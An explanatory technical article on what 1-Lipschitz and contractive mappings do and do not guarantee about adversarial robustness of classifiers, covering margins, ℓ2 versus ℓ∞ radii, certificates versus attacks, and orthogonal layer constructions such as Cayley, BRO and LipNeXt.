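# What a 1-Lipschitz Mapping Guarantees About Adversarial Robustness, and What It Does Not

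## What are a 1-Lipschitz mapping and an adversarial perturbation?

A 1-Lipschitz mapping, or non-expansive mapping, is a function that never increases the distance between two inputs. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually a small one, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Research on robustness connects the two because a model whose output can't change much when its input changes slightly should be hard to fool. This reasoning can lead to the claim that a system is adversarially robust because its mapping from input space is a contraction.

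Whether that claim is true depends on the metric, the margin, and the threat model, none of which it specifies. The metric is the measure of distance under which the mapping is a contraction. The margin is the amount by which the score of the model's top answer exceeds that of the runner-up. The threat model defines which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows.

*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) gives an example in networks that apply the same block repeatedly until the result settles. The method selects the solution closest to the query from a convex set of possible solutions. Mapping two points to their closest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them, so perturbing the query shifts the solution by at most the size of the perturbation. The paper calls this a robustness guarantee. The guarantee correctly bounds how far the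 solution moves, but it doesn't establish whether a shift of that size can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Distance

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. For example, a picture of three grey pixels, each on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), might have the values (0.20, 0.50, 0.90). If someone alters it to (0.23, 0.46, 0.90), the change is (0.03, −0.04, 0). The ℓ2 length of this change is its Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Its ℓ∞ length is the size of the largest change to any coordinate, here 0.04.

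One change to an image can be smaller than another in ℓ∞ but larger in ℓ2. Shifting all three pixels by 0.04 gives an ℓ∞ length of 0.04 and an ℓ2 length of about 0.069, while shifting one pixel by 0.06 gives 0.06 in both. The gap between the two lengths widens when more pixels change. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 0.04 gives an ℓ2 length of about 2.2, while the ℓ∞ length is still 0.04.

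Robustness papers often write distances as fractions such as 36/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255, about 0.141, allows a change of 36 levels in one colour value, or about 0.65 of a level in each of the 3,072 values. The same radius in ℓ∞ would allow every value to change by 36 levels at once, which anyone could see.

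### Lipschitz constants and contractions

The Lipschitz constant of a mapping f is the smallest number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where the double bars stand for length in the chosen distance. Tripling every pixel value has constant 3 and halving every value has constant 0.5. Shuffling the pixels into a new order changes no distance at all, so its constant is exactly 1. A mapping is 1-Lipschitz, or non-expansive, if its constant is at most 1. It is a contraction if its constant is strictly below 1. Halving is a contraction; shuffling is only non-expansive.

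The Lipschitz constant depends on both the mapping and the distance used. If a mapping averages the three pixels and each pixel shifts by 0.04, the average also shifts by 0.04, and the constant with respect to ℓ∞ is 1. With respect to ℓ2, the constant is 1/√3, about 0.58. The mapping is therefore a contraction in ℓ2 but only non-expansive in ℓ∞.

In many robustness claims, "contraction" loosely means any 1-Lipschitz mapping. Banach's fixed-point theorem requires a contraction in the strict sense that maps a complete space into itself. Such a mapping leaves exactly one point unchanged, and applying it repeatedly from any starting point leads to that point. The theorem does not apply to a classifier's choice of class, because a classifier maps images to a different space, that of lists of class scores.

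Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, apply the theorem where it fits, to their defence's internal loop, in which a model's image features and text features correct each other. They estimate that one round of this loop has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.0001 for a fixed image, so the loop settles almost at once. To bound the effect of changing the image, they need a second constant that measures how strongly the loop's image-dependent step responds to its input, and the contraction doesn't make that constant small. Their robustness percentages come from attacks on the whole system by an adversary with access to all its components.

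### Scores, answers and margins

A classifier uses a continuous score function to give each class a number, then picks the class with the highest number. If the scores are 2.1 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for "ship", the answer is "cat" and the margin, the difference between the two highest scores, is 0.7.

Choosing the highest score makes a classifier's answer discontinuous, even when the scores themselves are continuous. Suppose a picture changes gradually from a cat into a dog. The cat score falls and the dog score rises, but the answer stays "cat" until the scores cross, then switches to "dog". Images on either side of the crossing can be arbitrarily close together and still get different answers. If two different answers count as a distance of 1 apart, a pair of images 0.001 apart requires L to be at least 1,000, and a pair 0.000001 apart requires at least a million, so no finite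 L is large enough for every pair. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) therefore note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled Lipschitz constants, that no classifier is strictly Lipschitz unless it always gives the same answer. "A Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for one whose score function is Lipschitz.

A bound on the scores protects the answer only if the margin is large enough relative to the bound. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Pay attention to your loss* by rescaling a network. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary feed-forward network by its Lipschitz constant L makes the network 1-Lipschitz. The highest score is still the highest, so every input gets the same answer as before, and every attack that worked before still works. The margin is also divided by L, so a network with L = 1,000 and a margin of 7 at some image becomes one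 with L = 1 and a margin of 0.007. Since any such network can be made 1-Lipschitz this way, being 1-Lipschitz is not by itself evidence of robustness.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, give the constant function as the extreme case. Its Lipschitz constant is L = 0, so no change to the input can change its output, but it is useless for prediction.

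Even a strict contraction needs a margin. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs image classifiers from a chain of D blocks, each with an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most some λ below 1. The proof that such a classifier withstands every change up to size ε requires the margin at the image to exceed ε · λᴰ multiplied by two constants, one for the network's front end and one for its final layer. With ten blocks and λ = 0.9, λᴰ is about 0.35, so the blocks cut the required margin to roughly a third. For 1-Lipschitz scores in general, dividing the margin by a constant that depends on how distance is measured gives a radius within which the answer cannot change.

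### The discovery of adversarial examples

Researchers first studied such perturbations as a computer security problem. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) considers an attacker who alters only the item being classified, not the training data. It describes the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, as researchers still do in threat models. Its main test case was detecting malicious PDF files from counts of the keywords in each file. Adding objects to a PDF is easy, but removing them tends to corrupt the file, so the attacker could only raise the counts, up to a fixed total.

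An attacker with full knowledge of the model could follow the gradient of the score function towards "legitimate". Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Evasion was only slightly less likely when the attacker knew the type of classifier and the features, but not the trained model, and had to train a substitute model on 100 samples.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the change of smallest ℓ2 length that would make a network assign a given image to a chosen wrong class, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The exact problem is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser, which found adversarial examples for every sample on every network they studied. They made AlexNet,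 an image-recognition network from 2012, label assorted photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Random noise is far less damaging than adversarial perturbations. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) therefore defines the perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case". A model can do well on noisy photographs and still fail on nearly every image an attacker has prepared.

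Perturbations made for one model also caused errors in others. Szegedy and colleagues trained digit classifiers on two separate halves of a dataset. They made perturbations for a network trained on one half and scaled them up to a standard deviation of 0.1. A network trained on the other half misclassified 43% of the images with these perturbations, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size. An attacker who cannot see inside the target (a "black-box" attacker, as opposed to a "white-box" one with full access) can therefore prepare the attack on a different network.

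To explain the instability, they treated a network as a chain of layers, each with its own Lipschitz constant. If one layer can stretch a change by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the pair can stretch it by at most L₁ · L₂, and the same rule extends to the whole chain. For eight layers of AlexNet, they computed upper bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, whose product is about 793,000. This bound alone would allow a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.001 to move the output by almost 800. The multiplication rule also suggests a remedy, because a chain of layers with constants of at most 1 is itself 1-Lipschitz.

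Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large product does not prove that adversarial examples exist, because the layers may not all stretch the same change by their maximum amount. They wrote that "small bounds guarantee that no such examples can appear". This is true only if the bounds are small relative to the margin; as the division trick shows, a small number alone is not enough. Under either reading, the guarantee does not cover changes that are large in ℓ2 but preserve the picture's meaning. The paper also uses "contractive" for mappings with a constant of at most 1, so this loose usage dates from the start of the field.

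### What attacks and certificates measure

Every correctly classified image has some distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Computing that distance exactly is usually too hard, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds on it. An attack that changes the answer with a perturbation of length 0.30 shows that the distance is at most 0.30, which is an upper bound on robustness. A certificate is a proved radius around one input within which the answer cannot change. A certificate of 0.12 gives a lower bound, because it shows that the distance is more than 0.12. A failed attack gives no bound, since a better attack may succeed.

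Better attacks have often succeeded. Khan and colleagues report that in 2020 Croce and Hein tested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four complementary attacks. All but one of the defences had lower accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a model's prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong about an image can have a large certificate, and will then be wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. The usual summary figures therefore include only correct predictions.

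- **Certified accuracy** is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate of at least a stated radius.
- **Empirical robust accuracy** is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a particular set of attacks.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack achieves its stated goal.

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 60 of those have an ℓ2 certificate of at least 36/255. Attacks limited to the same distance change the model's prediction on 20 of the 90. Certified accuracy is 60% and empirical robust accuracy is 70%. The true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%, because ten of the correctly classified images have neither a certificate nor a known successful attack. The attack success rate is 20 out of 90, or 22%.

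Training a model with a Lipschitz constraint does not by itself certify its accuracy under attack. Khan and colleagues report that their constrained model keeps about 52.9% accuracy on handwritten digits under an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20. They call this result empirical because their training enforces the constraint only at sampled points.

Attack success rates are also commonly used to measure jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rate is the fraction of tested requests on which an evaluator judges the attack successful. It depends on who or what judges the attack and on the number of tries. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

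## What does the 1-Lipschitz bound guarantee for a single input?

If a classifier's scores have a known Lipschitz constant, running the classifier once on an input lets us compute a radius within which its answer cannot change. The radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant and by a factor that depends on the norm used to measure distance (√2 for ℓ2). Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for individual inputs, using the slope of the scores near the input. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derived the version with one Lipschitz constant for the whole network and the factor √2.

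### The margin theorem

Let F be a score function whose Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is at most L, and let M be its margin at an input x. The theorem is that F gives the same answer at x + δ as at x whenever

‖δ‖₂ < M / (L√2).

The proof compares the winning class with one rival at a time. Let a be the amount by which the perturbation δ changes the winner's score, and b the amount by which it changes the rival's score. The gap between the two scores then changes by a − b. The Lipschitz bound limits the length of the whole list of score changes to L‖δ‖₂, and a and b are two entries in that list, so

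√(a² + b²) ≤ L‖δ‖₂.

|a − b| is at most √2 · √(a² + b²), because 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)² equals (a + b)², which is never negative. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 · L‖δ‖₂. It starts at M or more, so it stays positive when √2 · L‖δ‖₂ < M. The same argument holds for every other class, so the predicted class keeps the highest score. When ‖δ‖₂ equals the radius M/(√2 · L), two scores may tie.

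The factor √2 comes from the worst case, in which the highest score falls and the second-highest rises by the same amount. Suppose L = 1 and the two highest scores are 0.60 and 0.40, a margin of 0.20. Lowering the first by 0.10 and raising the second by 0.10 produces a tie at 0.50. This change has length √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.20/√2 ≈ 0.1414, so the perturbation must be at least that long. The certified radius is therefore about 0.1414, just over 36/255. Producing a tie by lowering the first score alone would take a perturbation of at least 0.20. With a margin of 0.01, the certified radius is only about 0.007, less than two levels of a single colour value on the scale from 0 to 255.

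The √2 is absent when a two-class classifier answers by the sign of a single score f(x). There is no second score to rise as the first falls, so a perturbation must move f by at least |f(x)| to change the answer. The radius is therefore |f(x)|/L. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this form to introduce its 1-Lipschitz image classifiers. Subtracting one score from another to get a single score does not by itself remove the √2, because the difference can have a Lipschitz constant as large as L√2.

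Brau and colleagues also state the theorem for other distances. If the same distance is used for inputs and scores, the factor is 1 for ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes), √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞. The factor for ℓ2 is also 2 if we know only that each score separately is L-Lipschitz, because the winning score could then fall by L‖δ‖₂ while the rival score rises by the same amount.

The proof does not depend on how the attacker finds the perturbation or what the attacker knows. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that such a guarantee also covers noise and sensor failure. The guarantee requires L to be a true upper bound, because too small a value would make the radius too large.

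### Tighter radii and the distance to the boundary

Several refinements bring the certified radius, a lower bound, closer to the true distance to the decision boundary, where the answer changes.

A bound that uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole list of scores treats all rival classes alike. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) instead divides the gap between the winner and each rival by that gap's own Lipschitz constant, and takes the smallest result as the radius. The runner-up therefore doesn't always determine the radius. Suppose the scores are 2.1 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for "ship", the cat–dog gap has constant 1.4 and the cat–ship gap has constant 6. The quotients are 0.5 for "dog" and 0.3 for "ship", so the radius is 0.3, even though "ship" has the lowest score.

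Hein and Andriushchenko also make the constant local. They add up the slope of the gap along the straight line from x to x + δ. If the slope stays below s everywhere within distance R of x, no perturbation shorter than both gap/s and R can close the gap. The guaranteed radius is therefore the smaller of the two, and they choose R to make it as large as possible.

A local constant helps because an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions, with steep changes between them. The steep zones determine the global constant, which applies even to inputs far from those zones. In the paper's experiments, the local constants were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones, but the paper derives the bound only for networks with one hidden layer and for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers. For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, and the radius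 is exactly the distance to the boundary.

For deeper networks, the certified radius can be far too small. In a small network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained in the ordinary way on images of 28 by 28 pixels, the median certified radius was 0.012, while an attack found adversarial perturbations with a median length of 0.97, about 80 times as long. Most of the gap came from their upper bound on L, which they computed layer by layer and estimated to be about 40 times the network's real global constant. Even exact local constants would have left the radius about 1.8 times too small. For a network trained to have large margins relative to L, the median radius was 1.02, and the attack's perturbations were typically 1.7 times as long as the certified radii. A small certified radius can therefore mean either that the answer is fragile or that the bound on L is loose.

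The radius can be exact for a nonlinear classifier as well. Béthune and colleagues consider a two-class score f(x) equal to the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score is 1-Lipschitz, and its certificate |f(x)| is the true distance. An attacker can follow the score's slope to the boundary in a single step of that length. The certificate rules out shorter attacks but doesn't make longer ones difficult.

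### Why a constant of 1 promises nothing by itself

Dividing a network's scores by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its answers or certificates. The original radius is M/(L√2). After the division, the margin is M/L and the constant is 1, so the radius is (M/L)/√2, which is the same. For the network with L = 1,000 and a margin of 7, the radius is about 0.005 before and after. The constant sets the scale of the scores, and computing a radius also requires the margin on that scale.

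A large margin is just as uninformative without the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, around an image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. The margin is 10.2 at the image but drops to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. By the theorem, the network's constant must be at least 10.2/(0.07 · √2), or about 103. Dividing the network's scores by its constant would leave a margin of no more than about 0.1. For comparison, they show a network built and trained to be 1-Lipschitz. Its certified radius is about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.34.

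The constraint doesn't restrict where the decision boundary lies. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, after replacing its labels with random ones. The network reached 99.96% accuracy, which it could only do by memorising the labels, since there was no pattern to learn. They also prove that, for any two-class classifier whose class regions are closed sets, some 1-Lipschitz score function gives the same answers. The constraint limits how steeply the scores can change, so a boundary that winds closely between the images leaves little room for a margin.

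Aiming for large certificates can produce a constant function, which is a strict contraction but useless for prediction. Tsuzuku and colleagues let the user choose the target radius, and they note that constant functions become optimal if that radius is extremely large.

### A contraction followed by another mapping

Many robustness claims concern only the first stage of a system, a mapping from the input space to some intermediate space. This stage is often called an encoder, and the part that turns its output into class scores is the head. Suppose f is the score function of a fragile classifier, and split it into

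e(x) = 0.01x and h(z) = f(100z).

The encoder e is a contraction with constant 0.01. The head h undoes the shrinking, so h(e(x)) = f(x) for every x. A perturbation of length 0.05 shrinks to 0.0005 in the intermediate space, and the head stretches it back to 0.05 before applying f. Every adversarial example for f therefore still works on the combined system. Since anyone can split any classifier this way, a contractive encoder alone does not guarantee anything about the robustness of the whole system.

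One remedy is to bound the whole chain by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its two stages. In the example, the encoder's constant is 0.01 and the head's is 100 times that of f, so the product is the constant of f.

The alternative is to measure the margin after the mapping and combine it with a known bound on the part of the network that follows. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) does this for a linear head, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. For each rival class, the score gap is divided by the ℓ2 length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The predicted class cannot change if the encoder's output moves by less than the smallest of these quotients. For example, if the smallest quotient comes from a gap of 0.5 and a weight difference of length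 5, the output can safely move by any distance less than 0.1. If the encoder is 1-Lipschitz, the same limit applies to the input. Doubling all the head's weights doubles both the gap and the weight difference, so this limit stays the same.

Nern and colleagues tested this condition on encoders that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, adding new linear heads for new tasks. Every image that met the condition kept its classification under attack, as did some images that failed it. For an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, almost no test image from two datasets of much smaller images met the condition, and accuracy fell steeply under attack. An encoder that is robust on its training data may therefore not be robust on other data. These results are also empirical, because Nern and colleagues estimated how far the encoder's output can move by attacking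 the encoder, and a stronger attack might move it further.

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) studies classifiers that first score 312 attributes of a bird, such as whether it has a curved beak, and then predict the species from those scores. Sridhar assumes that the mapping from pixels to attribute scores is L-Lipschitz. This correctly implies that moving the scores by some distance takes a pixel change of at least that distance divided by L. Sridhar concludes that defences in attribute space provide "genuine input-level security", but the paper doesn't report L, so the size of this minimum pixel change is unknown.

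The practical value of that conclusion depends on the size of L. At Sridhar's recommended setting, the attribute scores reportedly must shift by 14.30 to change the answer, up from 0.46 without the defence. With L = 1,000, that would guarantee a pixel radius of only about 0.014. With L = 793,000, the layer-by-layer bound that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet, the radius would be about 0.00002. Sridhar's abstract gives a figure of over 4,200, which cannot be a distance between two possible lists of attribute scores. Each list has 312 scores between 0 and 1, so two lists are at most √312, or about 17.7, apart.

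The head needs no bound in one case, when the encoder sends every input in some region to the same point. The head then receives the same values throughout that region and must give the same answer. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* uses this to build test cases for programs that check robustness. For each coordinate x, the encoder computes t + max(α − x, 0) + max(x − β, 0), which equals t for every x between α and β. The answer is therefore provably constant on the box formed by these intervals, however large the network that follows. Ordinary encoders only shrink the differences between inputs, and a head without a bound can amplify the differences that remain.

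### When a contraction brings classes closer together

A mapping that shrinks harmless differences may also shrink the differences between classes. This limits the radius any head can certify, because certified regions around two inputs with different answers cannot overlap: a point in both regions would have to get both answers. The two radii therefore add up to at most the distance between the inputs, and the same is true in the intermediate space.

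Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are 10 apart in pixel space, so each could have a radius of 5. A 1-Lipschitz encoder maps them to points only 0.1 apart. If the head's certified radii are converted to input radii using the encoder's constant of 1, the two radii can add up to at most 0.1. This loss occurs when the encoder greatly shrinks the distance between this pair but hardly shrinks distances in some other direction, so its constant stays close to 1. If the encoder instead shrinks all distances equally, as in e(x) = 0.01x, dividing the radii by its true constant of 0.01 allows them to add up to 10 again.

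Fazlyab and colleagues note that a network built from many 1-Lipschitz layers can become "overly contractive", because the true constant of each layer may be below 1. If ten layers each have a true constant of 0.9, a certificate that divides by 1 is only about a third as large as it could be.

A lower bound on distances prevents the squeezing. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) defines a mapping as bi-Lipschitz if there are constants 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂ such that, for every pair of inputs,

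L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖.

Two different inputs then never have the same output. With L₁ = 0.5, the cat and dog pictures would stay at least 5 apart. Researchers often want this property so that a model can recognise inputs unlike its training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the upper bound keeps meaningless pixel changes from altering the representation too much, while the lower bound prevents "feature collapse", where distinct examples have nearly the same representation. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) gives the same reasons and adds a training penalty that encourages both bounds.

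The lower bound applies to every pair of inputs, including two copies of a picture that differ only by noise. It preserves distance between classes, but it doesn't identify which differences matter for classification. Most complete classifiers can't satisfy a lower bound because they reduce the number of dimensions. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves that no mapping that does this is bi-Lipschitz, and describes an algorithm for finding pairs of images that are far apart but have almost identical features. A CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 numbers into ten scores, so only an encoder that keeps the number of dimensions could satisfy a lower bound.

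### Wrong answers and inputs near the boundary

The proof of the margin theorem doesn't use the correct label, so a wrong prediction can be certified too. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz classifier gives a photograph of a dog 0.90 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", and these are the two highest scores. The margin is 0.70 and the certified radius is about 0.49. The classifier will still predict "cat" under any perturbation within that radius. The network that memorised random labels can also have valid certificates for meaningless answers.

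Papers differ on how to treat misclassified inputs. Brau and colleagues define the margin as the highest score minus the second-highest, so a wrong answer gets a certificate like any other. Tsuzuku and colleagues start from the score of the correct class, so a misclassified input has a negative margin and no certified radius. Béthune and colleagues average the certificates over a dataset and count those for wrong answers as negative, because they consider confidence in an error worse than no confidence.

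Inputs near the decision boundary have a certified radius near zero, whether the classifier's answers are right or wrong. If a point 0.01 away from an input gets a different answer, no valid certificate for that input can exceed 0.01. In a 1-Lipschitz classifier, the margin at that input is at most 0.014. Every classifier that gives more than one answer has such inputs, because gradually changing a picture of one class into a picture of another must cross the boundary. Training can move the boundary away from typical images but cannot remove it. This is why researchers report certified accuracy at a chosen radius rather than one radius that holds for every input.

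### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

A certificate in one distance implies a certificate in another, but the converted radius can be much smaller. For an input with d coordinates, the ℓ2 length of a change is at most √d times its ℓ∞ length, with equality when every coordinate changes by the same amount. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore covers all changes with ℓ∞ length up to r/√d.

For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers an ℓ∞ change of only about 0.65/255. Covering a change of 8/255 in every value would take an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74, which requires a margin of about 2.46 for a 1-Lipschitz classifier. The same ℓ2 radius covers a smaller ℓ∞ change in larger images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 36/255 covers an ℓ∞ change of less than 0.1/255.

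Conversely, an ℓ∞ radius of r guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only r, because changing a single coordinate by r is a change of length r in both distances. Tsuzuku and colleagues convert their median ℓ2 radius of 1.02 to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.036 for images of 28 by 28 pixels. They compare this with Kolter and Wong's method, which certified the same network design at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of images. Kolter and Wong's result is stronger in ℓ∞, but on its own it implies an ℓ2 radius of only 0.1.

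The ℓ2 certificates can also rule out attacks that change one pixel by a large amount, which an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 does not cover. When greyscale values run from 0 to 1, a change to one pixel has an ℓ2 length of at most 1. The certified radius was larger than 1 for more than half of the test images, so no change to a single pixel in those images, even from black to white, could alter the network's answer.

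## How is a network made 1-Lipschitz, and how much robustness does it then certify?

Designers keep a network's Lipschitz constant at most 1 by building it from layers that cannot stretch distances, and they train it with a loss that rewards large margins. The strongest published network of this kind, LipNeXt (2026), certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. On ImageNet at radius 1, a LipNeXt model certifies 22.4%, less than half the share that randomized smoothing certifies by voting over noisy copies of each image.

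### Why layers should preserve length

Most layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights W and add a constant vector. As Brau and colleagues explain, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of such a layer is the largest singular value of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any change in its input. The layers are separated by activation functions, simple nonlinear functions most of which have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Multiplying the layers' largest singular values therefore gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

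For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a loose bound because different layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has constant 2, so the bound is 4. Together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the bound is 4¹⁰, about a million, and the true constant is still 1.

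Dividing each layer by its own largest singular value, as Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2018, makes 1 a valid upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but the true constant can be much smaller. For example, if two normalized layers multiply the coordinates by (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1), together they shrink every change to a quarter of its length. A certified radius computed with a constant of 1 is then a quarter of the size it could be, and after ten such pairs the output hardly responds to the input.

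The problem disappears if W is orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. All singular values of an orthogonal matrix are 1. It rotates or reflects its input, which preserves the length of any change to that input, so a product of orthogonal matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

### An orthogonal layer worked by hand

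The Cayley transform turns any square matrix θ into an orthogonal one. Training can adjust θ freely, and the layer uses

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ.

Let θ = [7, 0.8; 0.3, −2], with a semicolon between the rows. Subtracting θᵀ cancels the diagonal and leaves A = [0, 0.5; −0.5, 0]. Then I − A = [1, −0.5; 0.5, 1], and the inverse of I + A is the same matrix divided by 1.25. Multiplying the two gives

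W = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6].

Both columns have length √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1 and they are perpendicular, so W is orthogonal. It rotates the plane by about 53 degrees. The change (0.03, −0.04) becomes (0.05, 0), so its ℓ2 length stays at 0.05 but its ℓ∞ length grows from 0.04 to 0.05. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞, which is why the networks in this section have ℓ2 certificates.

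### A penalty during training

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the squared bars stand for the sum of the squared entries and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that gradient descent on the penalty alone, with a suitable step size, replaces each singular value s by s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997.

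During training, however, the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, and running the correction to convergence after every update takes too much computation. The weights of Parseval networks therefore end up only close to orthogonal, with no strict bound of 1 on the network's Lipschitz constant. If the largest singular value in each of 32 layers were 1.01, the product would be about 1.37, and a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 could be more than a third too large. A valid certificate has to use an upper bound on the constant computed from the trained weights.

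### A formula that always gives an admissible layer

The Cayley transform is one of many formulas that turn any θ into a 1-Lipschitz layer, so the bound holds at every step of training. The table gives five of them as Brau and colleagues list them. D is a diagonal matrix that holds the row sums of the absolute values in θᵀθ. σ is the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a constant vector.

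| Layer | Formula | Effect on the length of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | preserves it |
| SOC (skew-symmetric exponential) | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | preserves it if the series is complete |
| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | preserves it |
| AOL | θD^(−1/2) | never increases it |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b) | never increases it |

For the matrix A in the worked example, the full SOC series is a rotation by 0.5 radians. Stopping after the A²/2 term gives the matrix [0.875, 0.5; −0.5, 0.875], which stretches every change by 0.8%. Over 32 layers that would compound to 28%, so an SOC layer needs enough terms to make the error negligible.

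BRO produces reflections. With θ a single column (1, 2), the formula gives [0.6, −0.8; −0.8, −0.6], which mirrors the plane in a line.

AOL rescales the columns of θ. It turns the matrix that doubles one coordinate and halves the other into I, which preserves length, whereas dividing that matrix by its largest singular value shrinks one coordinate to a quarter of its size. When the columns of θ are not perpendicular, the rescaled matrix shortens some vectors. For θ = [1, 1; 0, 1], AOL divides the columns by √2 and √3, which gives singular values of 1 and about 0.41. According to Hu and colleagues, AOL and SLL layers still become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

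Convolutions, in which an image network applies the same small filter at every position, are harder to constrain because each one corresponds to a very large matrix. Cayley and BRO layers use the Fourier transform to split a convolution into one small matrix per frequency, then apply the formula to each matrix. Every layer must therefore compute a forward and an inverse transform, even after training. Other implementations build the filter directly. One of these, *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of orthogonal layers, reports a slowdown of about 10% compared with unconstrained convolutions on ImageNet.

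A certificate depends only on the network as a whole, so requiring every layer to be 1-Lipschitz is stricter than necessary. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) constrains a block of several layers jointly, so a layer inside the block may enlarge a change in its input if the others compensate. The paper reports accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL layers on 121 tabular datasets. These results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on large image collections.

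### An optimiser that stays on the orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt trains W directly, without θ. A two-dimensional rotation is determined by one number, its angle, but an ordinary gradient step changes all four entries of the matrix independently, so the result is no longer a rotation. Hu and colleagues remove the part of the gradient that points away from the orthogonal matrices, then multiply W by the exponential of what remains. This exponential is a small rotation, so W stays orthogonal.

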